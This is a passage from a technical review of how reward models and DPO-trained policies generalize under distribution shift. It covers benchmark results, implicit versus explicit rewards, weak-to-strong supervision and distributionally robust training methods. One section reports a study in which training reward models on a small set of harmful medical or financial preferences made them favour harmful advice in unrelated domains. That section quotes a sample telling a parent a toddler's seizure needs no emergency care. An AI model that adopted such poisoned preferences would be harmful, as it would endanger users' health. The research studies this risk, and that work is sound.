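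Clymer and colleagues then compared several training methods on the 15 hardest shifts. The last column below gives the accuracy gained over the untrained rule, as a percentage of the accuracy the model could reach with training on the test domain. A perfect method would score about 48.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Gain on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA (trains small add-on matrices) | 94% | 4 |
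| Mass Mean Shift | 86% | 12 |
| Contrastive Representation Arithmetic | 85% | 9 |
| Prompt tuning | 84% | −1 |
| Contrast Consistent Search | 53% | 4 |

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites the study as evidence that in-distribution accuracy does not predict generalization. The study itself states only that the two do not necessarily correspond. All the methods in the table except LoRA and prompt tuning read a direction from the model's internal representations, and these methods rank in nearly the same order on in-distribution accuracy as on generalization.

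LoRA's poor result is also partly due to the choice of shifts, because the benchmark contains only those on which LoRA, the standard fine-tuning method, generalized badly. Over the full set of large shifts, LoRA and Mass Mean Shift tied at 7. The accuracies in the middle column are averages over the test domains, so they seem to measure how well a method learns those datasets when trained on them. A developer would normally have a different number, which is a particular model's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own training set.

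One shift closer to the developer's problem uses training pairs in which the preferred response is always the shorter one and test pairs in which it is always the longer one. LLaMA-30B kept favouring short responses even when a tenth of the training pairs came from the test domain, although its training loss fell almost to zero. For a shift involving sycophancy, six test-domain pairs out of 650 were enough to change the model's behaviour greatly. A developer could not have distinguished these cases by training accuracy.

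### Implicit and explicit reward

Lin and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models by training both kinds from each of three language models on each of three preference datasets. On held-out pairs from the training datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in 52 per cent of the runs. On five other datasets, it was the more accurate of the two over 90 per cent of the time.

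The detailed results suggest that the headline figures, a mean drop of 3 per cent and a maximum of 7, measure how much worse the implicit model does than the explicit one on unfamiliar data. That gap averages 2.8 points over the nine combinations of model and training set. The drop from familiar to unfamiliar pairs, which the headline figures could be mistaken for, is much larger, at 13.2 points for the implicit models and 10.4 for the explicit ones.

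In three of the nine combinations, the implicit model led by at least two points on familiar pairs. It trailed on unfamiliar pairs every time:

| Language model and training data | Familiar pairs: implicit | Familiar pairs: explicit | Unfamiliar pairs: implicit | Unfamiliar pairs: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-7B, Chatbot Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
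| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |

The middle row is weak evidence, because the accuracies there varied by one to four points between seeds.

The choice of reward model also affected the policy. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label the policy's new responses. The policy won 13.9 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4 when trained on the explicit model's labels and 11.1 per cent when trained on the implicit model's. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to robustness, but the explicit model was also nearly three points better on familiar pairs, so the experiment can't show whether robustness or better performance on familiar pairs was responsible.

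### Why the wording matters more to an implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each model computes its score. An explicit reward model takes the embedding of the whole prompt and response and multiplies it by a single vector of weights. If training changes only that vector, an update on one pair changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

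h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. A new response gains reward if its embedding is more aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's, even if they have no words in common.

An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 0.5, No 0.2, Sure 0.2 and Never 0.1. Training on a pair that prefers Yes to No raises the score of Yes by a small amount s and lowers the score of No by s. This increases the softmax total, so the log probabilities of Sure and Never both fall by (0.5 − 0.2)s = 0.3s. Sure therefore loses reward although it means the same as Yes, and the margin between Sure and Never stays the same.

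Razin and colleagues prove the general version for one-token responses when only the network's last layer is trained. The implicit reward ties on pairs whose tokens never occurred in training, and they count a tie as half right, so its accuracy on these pairs stays at 50 per cent however long training runs. An explicit reward model trained on the same data can rank such pairs correctly if the embeddings reflect meaning. The result follows from Im and Li's margin equation and complements Im and Li's guarantee, which holds for new prompts with the same responses.

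On longer responses, implicit reward models can do worse than chance. The tokens follow different contexts, so the changes no longer cancel, and raising one word's probability tends to lower that of words that could have replaced it. Razin and colleagues trained four small models on persona statements with eight fixed responses, four that agreed and four that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100 per cent and the implicit ones about 2 per cent. With so few responses to learn from, a model can easily come to rely on exact wording, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about ordinary datasets.

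They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model has the harder job because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implicit model recognized 99.3 per cent of the correct routes in new pairs, slightly more than the explicit model, yet never produced a correct route itself. It evidently did not have to learn to write correct routes in order to recognize them.

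A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained all their weights. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
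| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The two maths-trained reward models were equally accurate on new pairs from their own dataset but differed by 47 points on another set of maths problems. This is the clearest case in this literature of in-distribution accuracy failing to distinguish two reward models. Among the models trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward models beat the implicit ones by more than ten points on familiar pairs but trailed them by ten on maths and code.

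That last reversal may not be reliable. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the explicit model scored 83.0 per cent and the implicit one 71.7. Differences in training probably matter, since their implicit models reached 75 to 82 per cent on UltraFeedback itself after a search for good training settings. RewardBench's maths pairs also have the boxed-answer flaw that Wu and colleagues found. The weakness under changes of wording has better support, since it follows from the theory and appeared with both training sets.

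### Strong students with weak teachers

Labels can also come from a model less capable than the one being trained. Researchers use this setup, called weak-to-strong training, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that know more than they do. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on correct labels from half of a dataset. They used this teacher to label the other half, then trained a larger student on those labels. The teacher and student were either Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters or Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion.

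The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each student was trained on one dataset and tested on all three in its category. Le and colleagues report three measures of transfer. Raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the training dataset. Absolute out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset. The net transfer score is the absolute out-of-distribution gain minus any amount by which the student fell below the teacher on the training dataset.

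They compared several ways of using the teacher's labels. Plain training copies them. Confidence-based training adds a reward for confident predictions, so that the student copies fewer of the teacher's errors. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for and against each response and the weak model picks the final label. These examples show how differently gains can carry over, in percentage points:

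| Student | Method | Gain at home | Gains elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | Plain | +3.13 | HelpSteer3 +4.59, UltraFeedback +4.98 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | Plain | +1.74 | HelpSteer3 +5.79, Anthropic Helpful +0.60 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | Confidence | −2.12 | Anthropic Helpful +8.06, UltraFeedback +7.64 |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | Confidence | +1.23 | Anthropic Harmless −0.39, RAIL +1.54 |
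| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | SEAM | +3.36 | Anthropic Harmless −8.49, RAIL −2.67 |

In a rough count of the full results, students that beat their teacher on their own dataset also beat it in 50 of 58 tests on other datasets, while students that did worse than their teacher on their own dataset beat it in 25 of 36. The difference comes entirely from SEAM, which often lost ten points or more on its own dataset. Without SEAM, the counts are 48 of 54 (89 per cent) and 14 of 16 (88 per cent). An 8-billion-parameter student usually outperforms a much smaller teacher on new data, whether or not it did so on its own dataset.

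Gains on in-distribution test sets predict little about accuracy on unfamiliar data, partly because many are only one or two points. HelpSteer3's test set has 915 pairs, so an accuracy near 75 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Weak-to-strong studies often use another measure, the share of the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain divided by the gain of an equally large model trained on correct labels. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, confidence-based training recovered 1,537.5 per cent of the gap, because the student gained 1.23 points and the model trained on correct labels gained only 0.08, or about one pair in a test set of 1,222. Le and colleagues warn that the ratio becomes extreme when the gap is small, and report it only for comparison with earlier work.

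Weak labels explain little of the drop in scores on new datasets. Even with correct labels from the source dataset, large models scored 5.2 points lower on the target dataset, on average, than models trained on it. Replacing the correct labels with a teacher's lowered scores by another 1.15 points under plain training. The datasets also differ in both their prompts and how responses were judged. Human raters compared the responses in Anthropic Helpful, while GPT-4 scored those in UltraFeedback on several criteria. Some of the 5.2 points may therefore reflect different standards for a good answer, which a student could not have learned from its own dataset.

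### Keeping the student near its starting point

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset pulls the student's internal representations towards features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = preference loss + λ · (average squared distance from the frozen model)

The distance is between the student's final-layer representations of the response tokens and those of a frozen copy made before training. It resembles the penalty in RLHF but applies to representations instead of probabilities.

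For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised the gain on HelpSteer3 itself from 1.71 to 3.57 points, on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 8.19, and on UltraFeedback from 4.80 to 7.93. The weakest of the three penalties tested, λ = 0.0001, worked best, so an even weaker one might do better. A simpler penalty on changes to the weights gave a larger gain on UltraFeedback, 9.03 points, but only 4.16 on Anthropic Helpful.

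ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons. This count includes both the plain gain on each new dataset and the net transfer score, which deducts points when a student loses accuracy on the dataset it was trained on. ANCHOR's students never lost accuracy there, so their two scores were identical, while the other methods often had points deducted. On the 24 plain comparisons on new datasets, ANCHOR was best or tied in 13, which is still a good result against three other methods. Its penalty added only about 14 per cent to training time in the run that was timed. ANCHOR did not help everywhere, however. For example, Qwen trained with it on HelpSteer3 gained 0.33 points on that dataset but fell 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

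### Harmful preferences that spread

In most of these experiments, researchers study preferences they hope will transfer, but in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied one that should not. Earlier work had shown that training a language model on a narrow kind of harmful answer can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash looked for the same effect in two strong open reward models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the harmful response marked as preferred. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure, and the preferred response says there is usually no need to go to the emergency department.

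The test had 799 new pairs from eight domains, including law, careers and home safety. A different language model wrote them, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognizing the training writer's style. Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same data, using either DPO or supervised tuning on the harmful responses alone. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful response:

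| Model | Llama, medical | Llama, financial | Qwen, medical | Qwen, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, before | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model, after | 87.6% | 97.6% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Language model, before | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Language model, after DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Language model, after supervised tuning | 54.2% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 47.4% |

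(Elsewhere the paper gives 95.5 per cent for the Llama reward model with financial training, but its results for the eight domains average 97.6.)

The effect was weaker on pairs less similar to the training material. On pairs about open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama reward model preferred the harmful response 16.9 per cent of the time after medical training and 36.9 per cent after financial training.

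Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The reward models' reversal is striking, but it can't be compared directly with the DPO results, because the language models were scored by which response was more probable per token, without subtracting the reference model's log probabilities. That measure is close to ranking accuracy, which Chen and colleagues showed DPO often leaves unchanged even on its own training pairs. The implicit reward might show a much larger shift towards harm. The DPO-tuned models' written answers are better evidence that these models were less affected. None of 800 sampled answers to open-ended questions was misaligned, compared with 1.2 to 8 per cent after supervised tuning.

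The reward models' internal representations help explain how so little data could reverse them. The reward is the length of the weight vector, times the length of the response's embedding, times the cosine of the angle between them. In the Llama reward model those lengths are about 0.99 and 145, and training hardly changed them. The cosines did change:

| Llama reward model | Cosine, sound advice | Cosine, harmful advice | Lead of sound advice in reward |
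|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.209 | −0.049 | 37.1 |
| Trained to prefer polite answers | 0.001 | −0.020 | 3.0 |
| Trained to prefer harmful medical advice | −0.000 | 0.018 | −2.6 |

The middle row is a control in which both medical answers were sound and the politer one was preferred. This training removed over nine-tenths of the gap between sound and harmful advice, although the model still preferred the sound response in 90.5 per cent of pairs. With harmful labels, the gap also shrank before the preference reversed. After 10 of 63 training steps, it had fallen to 8.3, but the model chose the harmful response in only 8 per cent of pairs. Once the gap is small, a rotation of about one degree reverses the preference. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the gap must shrink for the preference to reverse, and they ran almost every configuration only once.

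The property that makes explicit reward models robust to paraphrase may also let a harmful preference spread. If the model represents bad medical and legal advice similarly, a preference learned on one will carry over to the other, even though the words differ.

### Using in-distribution accuracy as a filter

A developer might train several reward models, keep the one with the highest accuracy on familiar pairs, and use it on something new. Le and colleagues' results allow a test of this policy. They cover two model families and six training datasets, with four methods for each of the twelve combinations. The reward model with the highest accuracy on familiar pairs also had the best average on the other two datasets in three or four of the twelve combinations, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. Picking at random would be right three times on average. But the chosen model was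 usually close to the best. It was within a point in ten combinations and trailed by about six and seven points in the other two.

Setting a minimum score on familiar data would not be safe either. In one of those two cases, the student that did best on unfamiliar data did worst on familiar data, scoring 64.2 per cent against 76.1 for the student the filter would have kept. Such a low score is a good reason to investigate a model but not a sufficient reason to discard it.

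The same problem appears when a reward model picks the best of several responses. For Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, plain training beat confidence-based training on HelpSteer3 itself, 75.7 per cent to 71.9. But when the students chose among four UltraFeedback responses, those given confidence-based training found the best one more often, 47.1 per cent against 45.2. These rates are much lower than accuracies on pairs because one wrong ranking can make the model pick the wrong response. For this reason *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models on diverse preferences, reports both pairwise and best-of-several accuracy. It also checks whether rankings stay the same when the prompt is paraphrased, since a model can find the best response and still order the others inconsistently.

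Choosing the training data may matter more than choosing among models trained on the same data. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested each on all three. The model trained on the matching dataset usually did best. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers a way to compare mismatched datasets, using the size of the reward margins and how well the training comparisons connect to those in the test distribution. On UltraFeedback, the model trained on SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, had the best connectivity, but the model trained on UltraFeedback itself was more accurate because its margins were much larger.

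A small labelled sample from the new domain measures accuracy more directly. With 500 pairs, an accuracy near 65 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to catch most errors of six or seven points, but not to rank models that differ by one point.

The sample needs its own labels that follow the standard the developer wants, because held-out pairs from the training dataset share whatever is wrong with its labels. After medical training, Puri and Prakash's Llama reward model preferred the harmful response in 99 per cent of new medical pairs, which would count as 99 per cent accuracy under the training labels. RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, only partly revealed the problem. The model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5, which was still above the unmodified Qwen reward model's 77.9. Its safety score fell by 11 points, which a developer would notice only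 by comparing it with the score from before the training.

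## Training methods designed for shifted data

A developer who expects unfamiliar prompts or new kinds of users can prepare for them during training as well as test for them afterwards. Some methods do this by changing the DPO loss, and others by changing how a reward model learns. Each method assumes something about how the new data may differ from the old, so its results partly test that assumption.

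### The worst loss within a radius

Distributionally robust optimization replaces the average training loss with a worst case. The developer picks a measure of distance between distributions and a radius ρ. Training then looks for the policy with the lowest value of

max over all distributions P within ρ of the training data: average DPO loss under P

Xu and colleagues (not the group that compared DPO with PPO) presented two versions at NeurIPS 2025. Both treat a prompt, its two responses and the label as one unit, so a single radius limits their combined change.

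KLDPO measures distance by the KL divergence. A distribution at a finite KL divergence from the training set can't contain pairs that the set lacks, so the worst case only reweights the training pairs, giving pair i a weight proportional to exp(lossᵢ/τ). A smaller τ makes the weights more uneven and corresponds to a larger radius.

WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the cost of turning one distribution into another by moving its examples. Its worst case can therefore include inputs that differ slightly from any in the data. Computing it exactly is impractical, so WDPO adds a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss:

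ρ · √( average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input )

The penalty is large when small changes to the input would change the loss a lot. Its mathematical justification assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. But the difference between two groups of users doesn't shrink when a developer collects more data from one of them.

### When one user in ten disagrees

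Suppose 90 per cent of raters prefer a thorough answer to a medical question and 10 per cent prefer a short one. If r is the reward margin of the thorough answer over the short one, a majority label has a loss of log(1 + e^(−r)) and a minority label has a loss of log(1 + e^r). DPO minimizes the average of these losses, weighted 90/10, which is lowest at r = log 9, or about 2.20. The majority loss is then 0.105, the minority loss 2.303 and the weighted average 0.325.

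With KLDPO's weights and τ = 1, the majority's weight becomes 0.9 × e^0.105 = 1 and the minority's becomes 0.1 × e^2.303 = 1. The two groups now count equally, and the weighted loss rises from 0.325 to 1.204. Training then lowers the margin, which reduces the minority's loss and makes the weights less extreme. It settles at r = log 3, with weights of 75 and 25 per cent. The KL divergence of that mix from the original is 0.092, so this is also the solution for a radius of 0.092.

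The table shows the average loss if the eventual users turn out to have a different mix of preferences:

| Radius | Margin | 90/10 | 75/25 | 50/50 | 10/90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.655 | 1.204 | 2.083 |
| 0.092 | 1.10 | 0.398 | 0.562 | 0.837 | 1.276 |
| 0.511 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Robust training makes the model favour the thorough answer less strongly, but it doesn't make the model favour the short one. At β = 0.1, even the margin of log 3 multiplies the odds of the thorough answer by 59,049. The radius of 0.511 is just large enough to reach an even split, where the best margin is zero and the reference model is left unchanged. A larger radius would not move the model towards the short answer, because a negative margin would give the majority the higher loss and the weights would shift back towards it. Even if 90 per cent of the eventual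 users wanted the short answer, the method could do no better than the reference model. A prompt that revealed which group a user belonged to would help much more, because the model could then give each group the answer that group prefers.

High-loss pairs may also come from careless labelling instead of a minority view, and KLDPO gives them more weight in either case. A method designed for noisy labels would reasonably give them less weight.

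### Guarantees and tests for WDPO and KLDPO

The main theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns log-linear policies, in which the score of each response is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let θ̂ be the weights that WDPO learns from n pairs and θ* the weights it would learn from unlimited data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|θ̂ − θ*|² ≤ √( 8K² log(2/δ) / (γ²λ²n) )

K is the largest possible loss, γ measures the curvature of the loss, and λ measures coverage, meaning how much the two responses in a pair differ in every direction of the feature space. This must hold for every distribution within the radius. The error in the weights shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times as many for DPO. The constants are also large enough that, with ten features, the best possible coverage, β = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and weight vectors of length at most 1, the bound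 is uninformative until n passes about 1.7 million.

The slow rate was a limitation of the earlier proof. Sahu and Wells (2026) proved in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that the error of both methods shrinks as n^(−1/2), like DPO's. They also found a gap in the earlier proof, which establishes a result for fixed weights and then applies it to weights that training has chosen from the data. Their proof closes the gap but still assumes coverage over all distributions within the radius.

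In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on synthetic preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text, then evaluated it as the reward shifted towards anger. DPO did best close to the training preferences and much worse further away, while the performance of the robust methods, WDPO and KLDPO, changed little. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on pairs of objectives from the ArmoRM reward model. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five evaluation objectives, including ones absent from training.

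The largest gains were on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. These gains are harder to credit to robustness. The table compares them with a DPO run on the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from *TPO*, which also used ArmoRM's labels but different prompts:

| Training run | Instruction following | Maths | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
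| DPO, Xu and colleagues | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| KLDPO (τ = 0.01), Xu and colleagues | 75 | 22 | 36 |
| DPO, *TPO* | 75.4 | 19.5 | 38.0 |

Ordinary DPO in the last row does about as well as KLDPO. The DPO run in the top row seems to have damaged the model's mathematical ability, and KLDPO may mainly have avoided that damage. The τ setting of 0.01 is also extreme, because a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times its weight. A few hard pairs could therefore dominate each update, so this is a large change to the training distribution.

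### Three radii instead of one

TPO, a later method, uses three radii, so it can allow for, say, large changes in prompts and small changes in preferences, which a single radius can't. At the group level, it allows the proportions of known groups in the data to change and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. At the prompt level, it makes small changes to the prompt's embedding that raise the loss. At the preference level, it allows a share ρ of the labels on any pair to flip. It keeps the candidate responses fixed, so it does not cover the new responses that a tuned policy may produce, which are the main focus of χPO.

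The preference-level worst case has a simple formula:

loss = log(1 + e^(−r)) + ρ · max(r, 0)

When raters agree unanimously on a pair, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at a margin of r = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), provided that ρ is below one half. At ρ = 0.1 this is log 9, which is DPO's margin for the 90/10 split, so the penalty has the same effect on the margin as if one rater in ten had disagreed.

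*TPO* tests the method on short emotional texts, again with rewards for fear and anger. The training data contain six clusters in unequal proportions. The tests make the proportions equal, replace at most one word per prompt with a synonym, shift most of the reward from fear to anger, or do all three. The results are the percentages of pairs that Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked correctly, with standard deviations over three seeds. Dr. DPO is a robust method designed for noisy training data.

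| Test data | DPO | Dr. DPO | WDPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 86.9 ± 0.3 | 84.8 ± 0.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 87.0 ± 0.7 |
| New group proportions | 81.8 ± 0.2 | 81.7 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.2 | 84.6 ± 1.0 |
| Synonyms in prompts | 83.2 ± 0.5 | 82.8 ± 0.7 | 85.1 ± 0.2 | 85.5 ± 0.9 |
| New preferences | 82.9 ± 0.5 | 82.2 ± 0.4 | 84.0 ± 0.7 | 85.4 ± 1.1 |
| All three changes | 82.6 ± 0.9 | 81.3 ± 0.9 | 84.2 ± 0.3 | 85.3 ± 0.8 |

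WDPO showed the expected trade-off here, losing two points in distribution and gaining one or two under each shift. TPO gained more under the shifts without the in-distribution loss, although its lead over WDPO on synonyms was well within the noise. With Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO's average accuracy was below DPO's in all five tests, so the trade-off did not recur.

TPO's gains over DPO are not always specific to shifted data. In the two Qwen models, they averaged 2.6 and 4.0 points under the shifts, compared with 0.1 and 1.1 in distribution. In the two Llama models, they were no larger under the shifts (1.1 and 5.2 points) than in distribution (1.8 and 5.3). For Llama, TPO looks like a generally better training method, or one that was better tuned, given its search grid of 640 possible combinations of settings.

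The shifts are also mild. Swapping the weights on fear and anger lowers DPO's accuracy by only four points in the small Qwen model and two in the small Llama model, so the old and new preferences must agree on most pairs, unlike those of the two groups in the medical example.

A larger test used UltraFeedback, with the dataset's own categories as groups. The researchers sampled new responses from the model being tuned and used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst for each prompt. After one pass through the data, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged 28.95 on the Open LLM Leaderboard with Dr. DPO, 28.77 with TPO, 28.30 with DPO and 28.00 with WDPO. *TPO* gives no error bars for this test, and the best and worst averages differ by less than a point, so the results provide little reason to prefer any of the methods. WDPO scored below DPO on instruction following, 47.9 against 51.3, whereas Xu and colleagues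 had found a small gain with the same base model.

### Training a reward model to transfer

A developer with preference data from many domains doesn't have to guess a radius, because the differences between those domains show what a shift can look like. Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, used them to train a reward model by meta-learning, which means practising on many tasks in order to do well on a new one. Each round has two stages:

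1. Fine-tune a policy on written answers from one domain, giving each answer a weight of exp(reward/β).
2. Check how well this policy ranks the domain's preference pairs, and adjust the reward model so that the policy would have ranked them better.

In a new domain, the developer runs only the first stage, which requires written answers but no preference labels. Pseudo-labelling, by contrast, requires a larger model to supply those labels.

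Jia tested the method on Flan-T5 XXL, an older model with 11 billion parameters, leaving out some domains each time, including four kinds of Amazon review and 18 Reddit forums. On the forums, GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the preferred human answer in 67 per cent of comparisons, averaged over the domains. The rate was 55 per cent for supervised tuning, 57 per cent for DPO trained on the other domains, and 60 per cent for PPO. The PPO policy had also trained on text from the new domain, as the method's policy had, so access to that text can't explain the method's whole gain. Jia doesn't report how much the results varied across training runs.

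The method's accompanying theorem shows that, under strong assumptions about the loss, training approaches a point where small changes to the reward model no longer help, up to a fixed error. This is a result about optimization and doesn't bound the error in a new domain. The method also needs the new domain to resemble the training domains in what makes an answer good. The reward model would score answers wrongly on a forum whose readers preferred the opposite qualities.

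### A tighter bound and a worse test score

Adaptive margins do not model a shift at all. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask a labeller to compare two preference pairs and say which preference is stronger. The weaker pair's current margin then becomes a target that the stronger pair has to exceed:

loss = −log σ( r_strong − r_weak )

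Training treats r_weak as a constant and clips it to a fixed range starting at zero. The comparisons were chosen in two ways. Equal sampling makes each pair the stronger one in the same number of comparisons. Random sampling draws two pairs at a time, so pairs with strong preferences are the stronger one more often.

A theorem for linear reward models bounds the error on new pairs from the training distribution. Apart from the training loss and a term that depends only on n, the bound is proportional to

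(1/n) · √( Σᵢ 1/mᵢ² )

where mᵢ is the target margin for pair i. Small targets are costly. If all the targets in a set of 10,000 are 1, this quantity is 0.010, and if a tenth of them are 0.1, it is 0.033. Random sampling uses fewer weak preferences, so Chittepu and colleagues expect it to have the tighter bound. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, trained on UltraFeedback with preference strengths taken from the dataset's scores:

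| Test | DPO | Equal sampling | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs, accuracy | 71.2% | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| RewardBench, overall | 75.5 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate corrected for length | 11.7% | 12.3% | 14.2% |

Chittepu and colleagues argue that the tighter bound matters more on RewardBench and AlpacaEval because these differ from the training data, whereas the UltraFeedback test pairs closely match it. If so, better in-distribution theory would help mainly on shifted data, which would support Im and Li's case for working on in-distribution guarantees first.

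But the theorem does not support this reading. It covers new pairs from the training distribution, and on the test closest to that setting, the method with the supposedly tighter bound did nine points worse. A simpler explanation is that the two methods train on different distributions. Random sampling rarely trains the model to get the weakest preferences right, while equal sampling gives them the same weight as any other pair, as the UltraFeedback test does. Chittepu and colleagues' breakdown shows that equal sampling improved accuracy on weak preferences but reduced it on strong ones, and the strong ones may matter more for the quality of written answers.

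Random sampling also lost its lead on RewardBench in a more realistic test, in which GPT-4.1-mini rated the strength of preferences for a sample of 5,000 pairs. All the methods scored between 73.1 and 73.8. A larger reward model still scored 62 per cent of the written answers above ordinary DPO's.

### Choosing the radius

Distributionally robust methods require a developer to set a limit on the size of the shift before seeing it. In the medical example, a radius of 0.092 guarantees a loss of at most 0.562 for any mix of the two groups up to 75/25. It guarantees nothing for an even split, where the loss is 0.837. It also raises the loss on the original mix from 0.325 to 0.398, so the model is worse if the users never change.

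Some shifts fall outside a KL ball of any radius. For example, no KL ball around a set of engineering questions includes cooking questions. A Wasserstein ball can include them, but only if its radius is as large as the distance between the two subjects, and a ball that large also includes many distributions that no user will ever produce.

A labelled sample from the new users would help set the radius, but a developer who had one could also train on it. In its emotion experiments, *TPO* instead selected all three radii by accuracy on validation data from the training distribution. Such data can't show how far future users will differ, and Teney and colleagues' warning about choosing models by in-distribution score also applies to choosing radii. The preference radius mattered most in *TPO*'s sensitivity tests, where moderate values improved accuracy and large ones reduced it.

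### Whether robust methods need an in-distribution guarantee

None of the robust methods relies on a theorem like Im and Li's. The training distribution lies within every radius, so a bound on the worst-case loss is also a bound on the in-distribution loss. A robust guarantee therefore includes an in-distribution guarantee, which doesn't have to be proved first. For the same reason, a robust guarantee is harder to make useful. A pair with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least log 2, so a worst-case loss of 0.562 only limits the error rate to 81 per cent, although the true worst-case error rate within that radius is 25 per cent.

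The theorems about WDPO, KLDPO and TPO bound how far the learned policy is from the best robust policy, but they don't show that the best robust policy performs well. In the medical example, the best robust policy at a radius of 0.511 is the reference model.

In-distribution theory can still help show what a robust loss does. TPO's preference penalty changes the σ(−r) term for each pair in Im and Li's margin equation to σ(−r) − ρ while the pair's margin is positive. In the earlier case with one concept and no noise, the margin on a new prompt is still *a* times the training margin, where *a* is the prompt's component along the learned direction. At ρ = 0.1, training margins stop growing at 2.20, so a prompt with *a* = −0.3 ends up at −0.66. Under ordinary DPO, its margin would keep falling as long as training continued. The penalty limits the model's confidence in the wrong answer but does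 not correct that answer.

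## Evidence from deployed models and production training

Users give commercial chatbots far more kinds of input than any benchmark contains, so developers' own reports are a useful check on the controlled experiments, though they are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training process for ChatGPT as supervised tuning on ideal responses, followed by reinforcement learning on a mixture of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. When a model trained this way fails, outsiders can rarely tell whether the preference data were responsible. They also can't see the training data, so they have to infer from the developer's disclosures whether an input was in distribution.

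### InstructGPT outside its tuning data

OpenAI disclosed more than usual about InstructGPT, an early model now mainly of historical interest. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from customers, and about 40 contractors provided demonstrations and rankings. A language classifier labelled about 96 per cent of the 110,000 data points as English, but Ouyang and colleagues estimated that the true share was at least 99 per cent. That would leave at most about 1,100 data points for all other languages.

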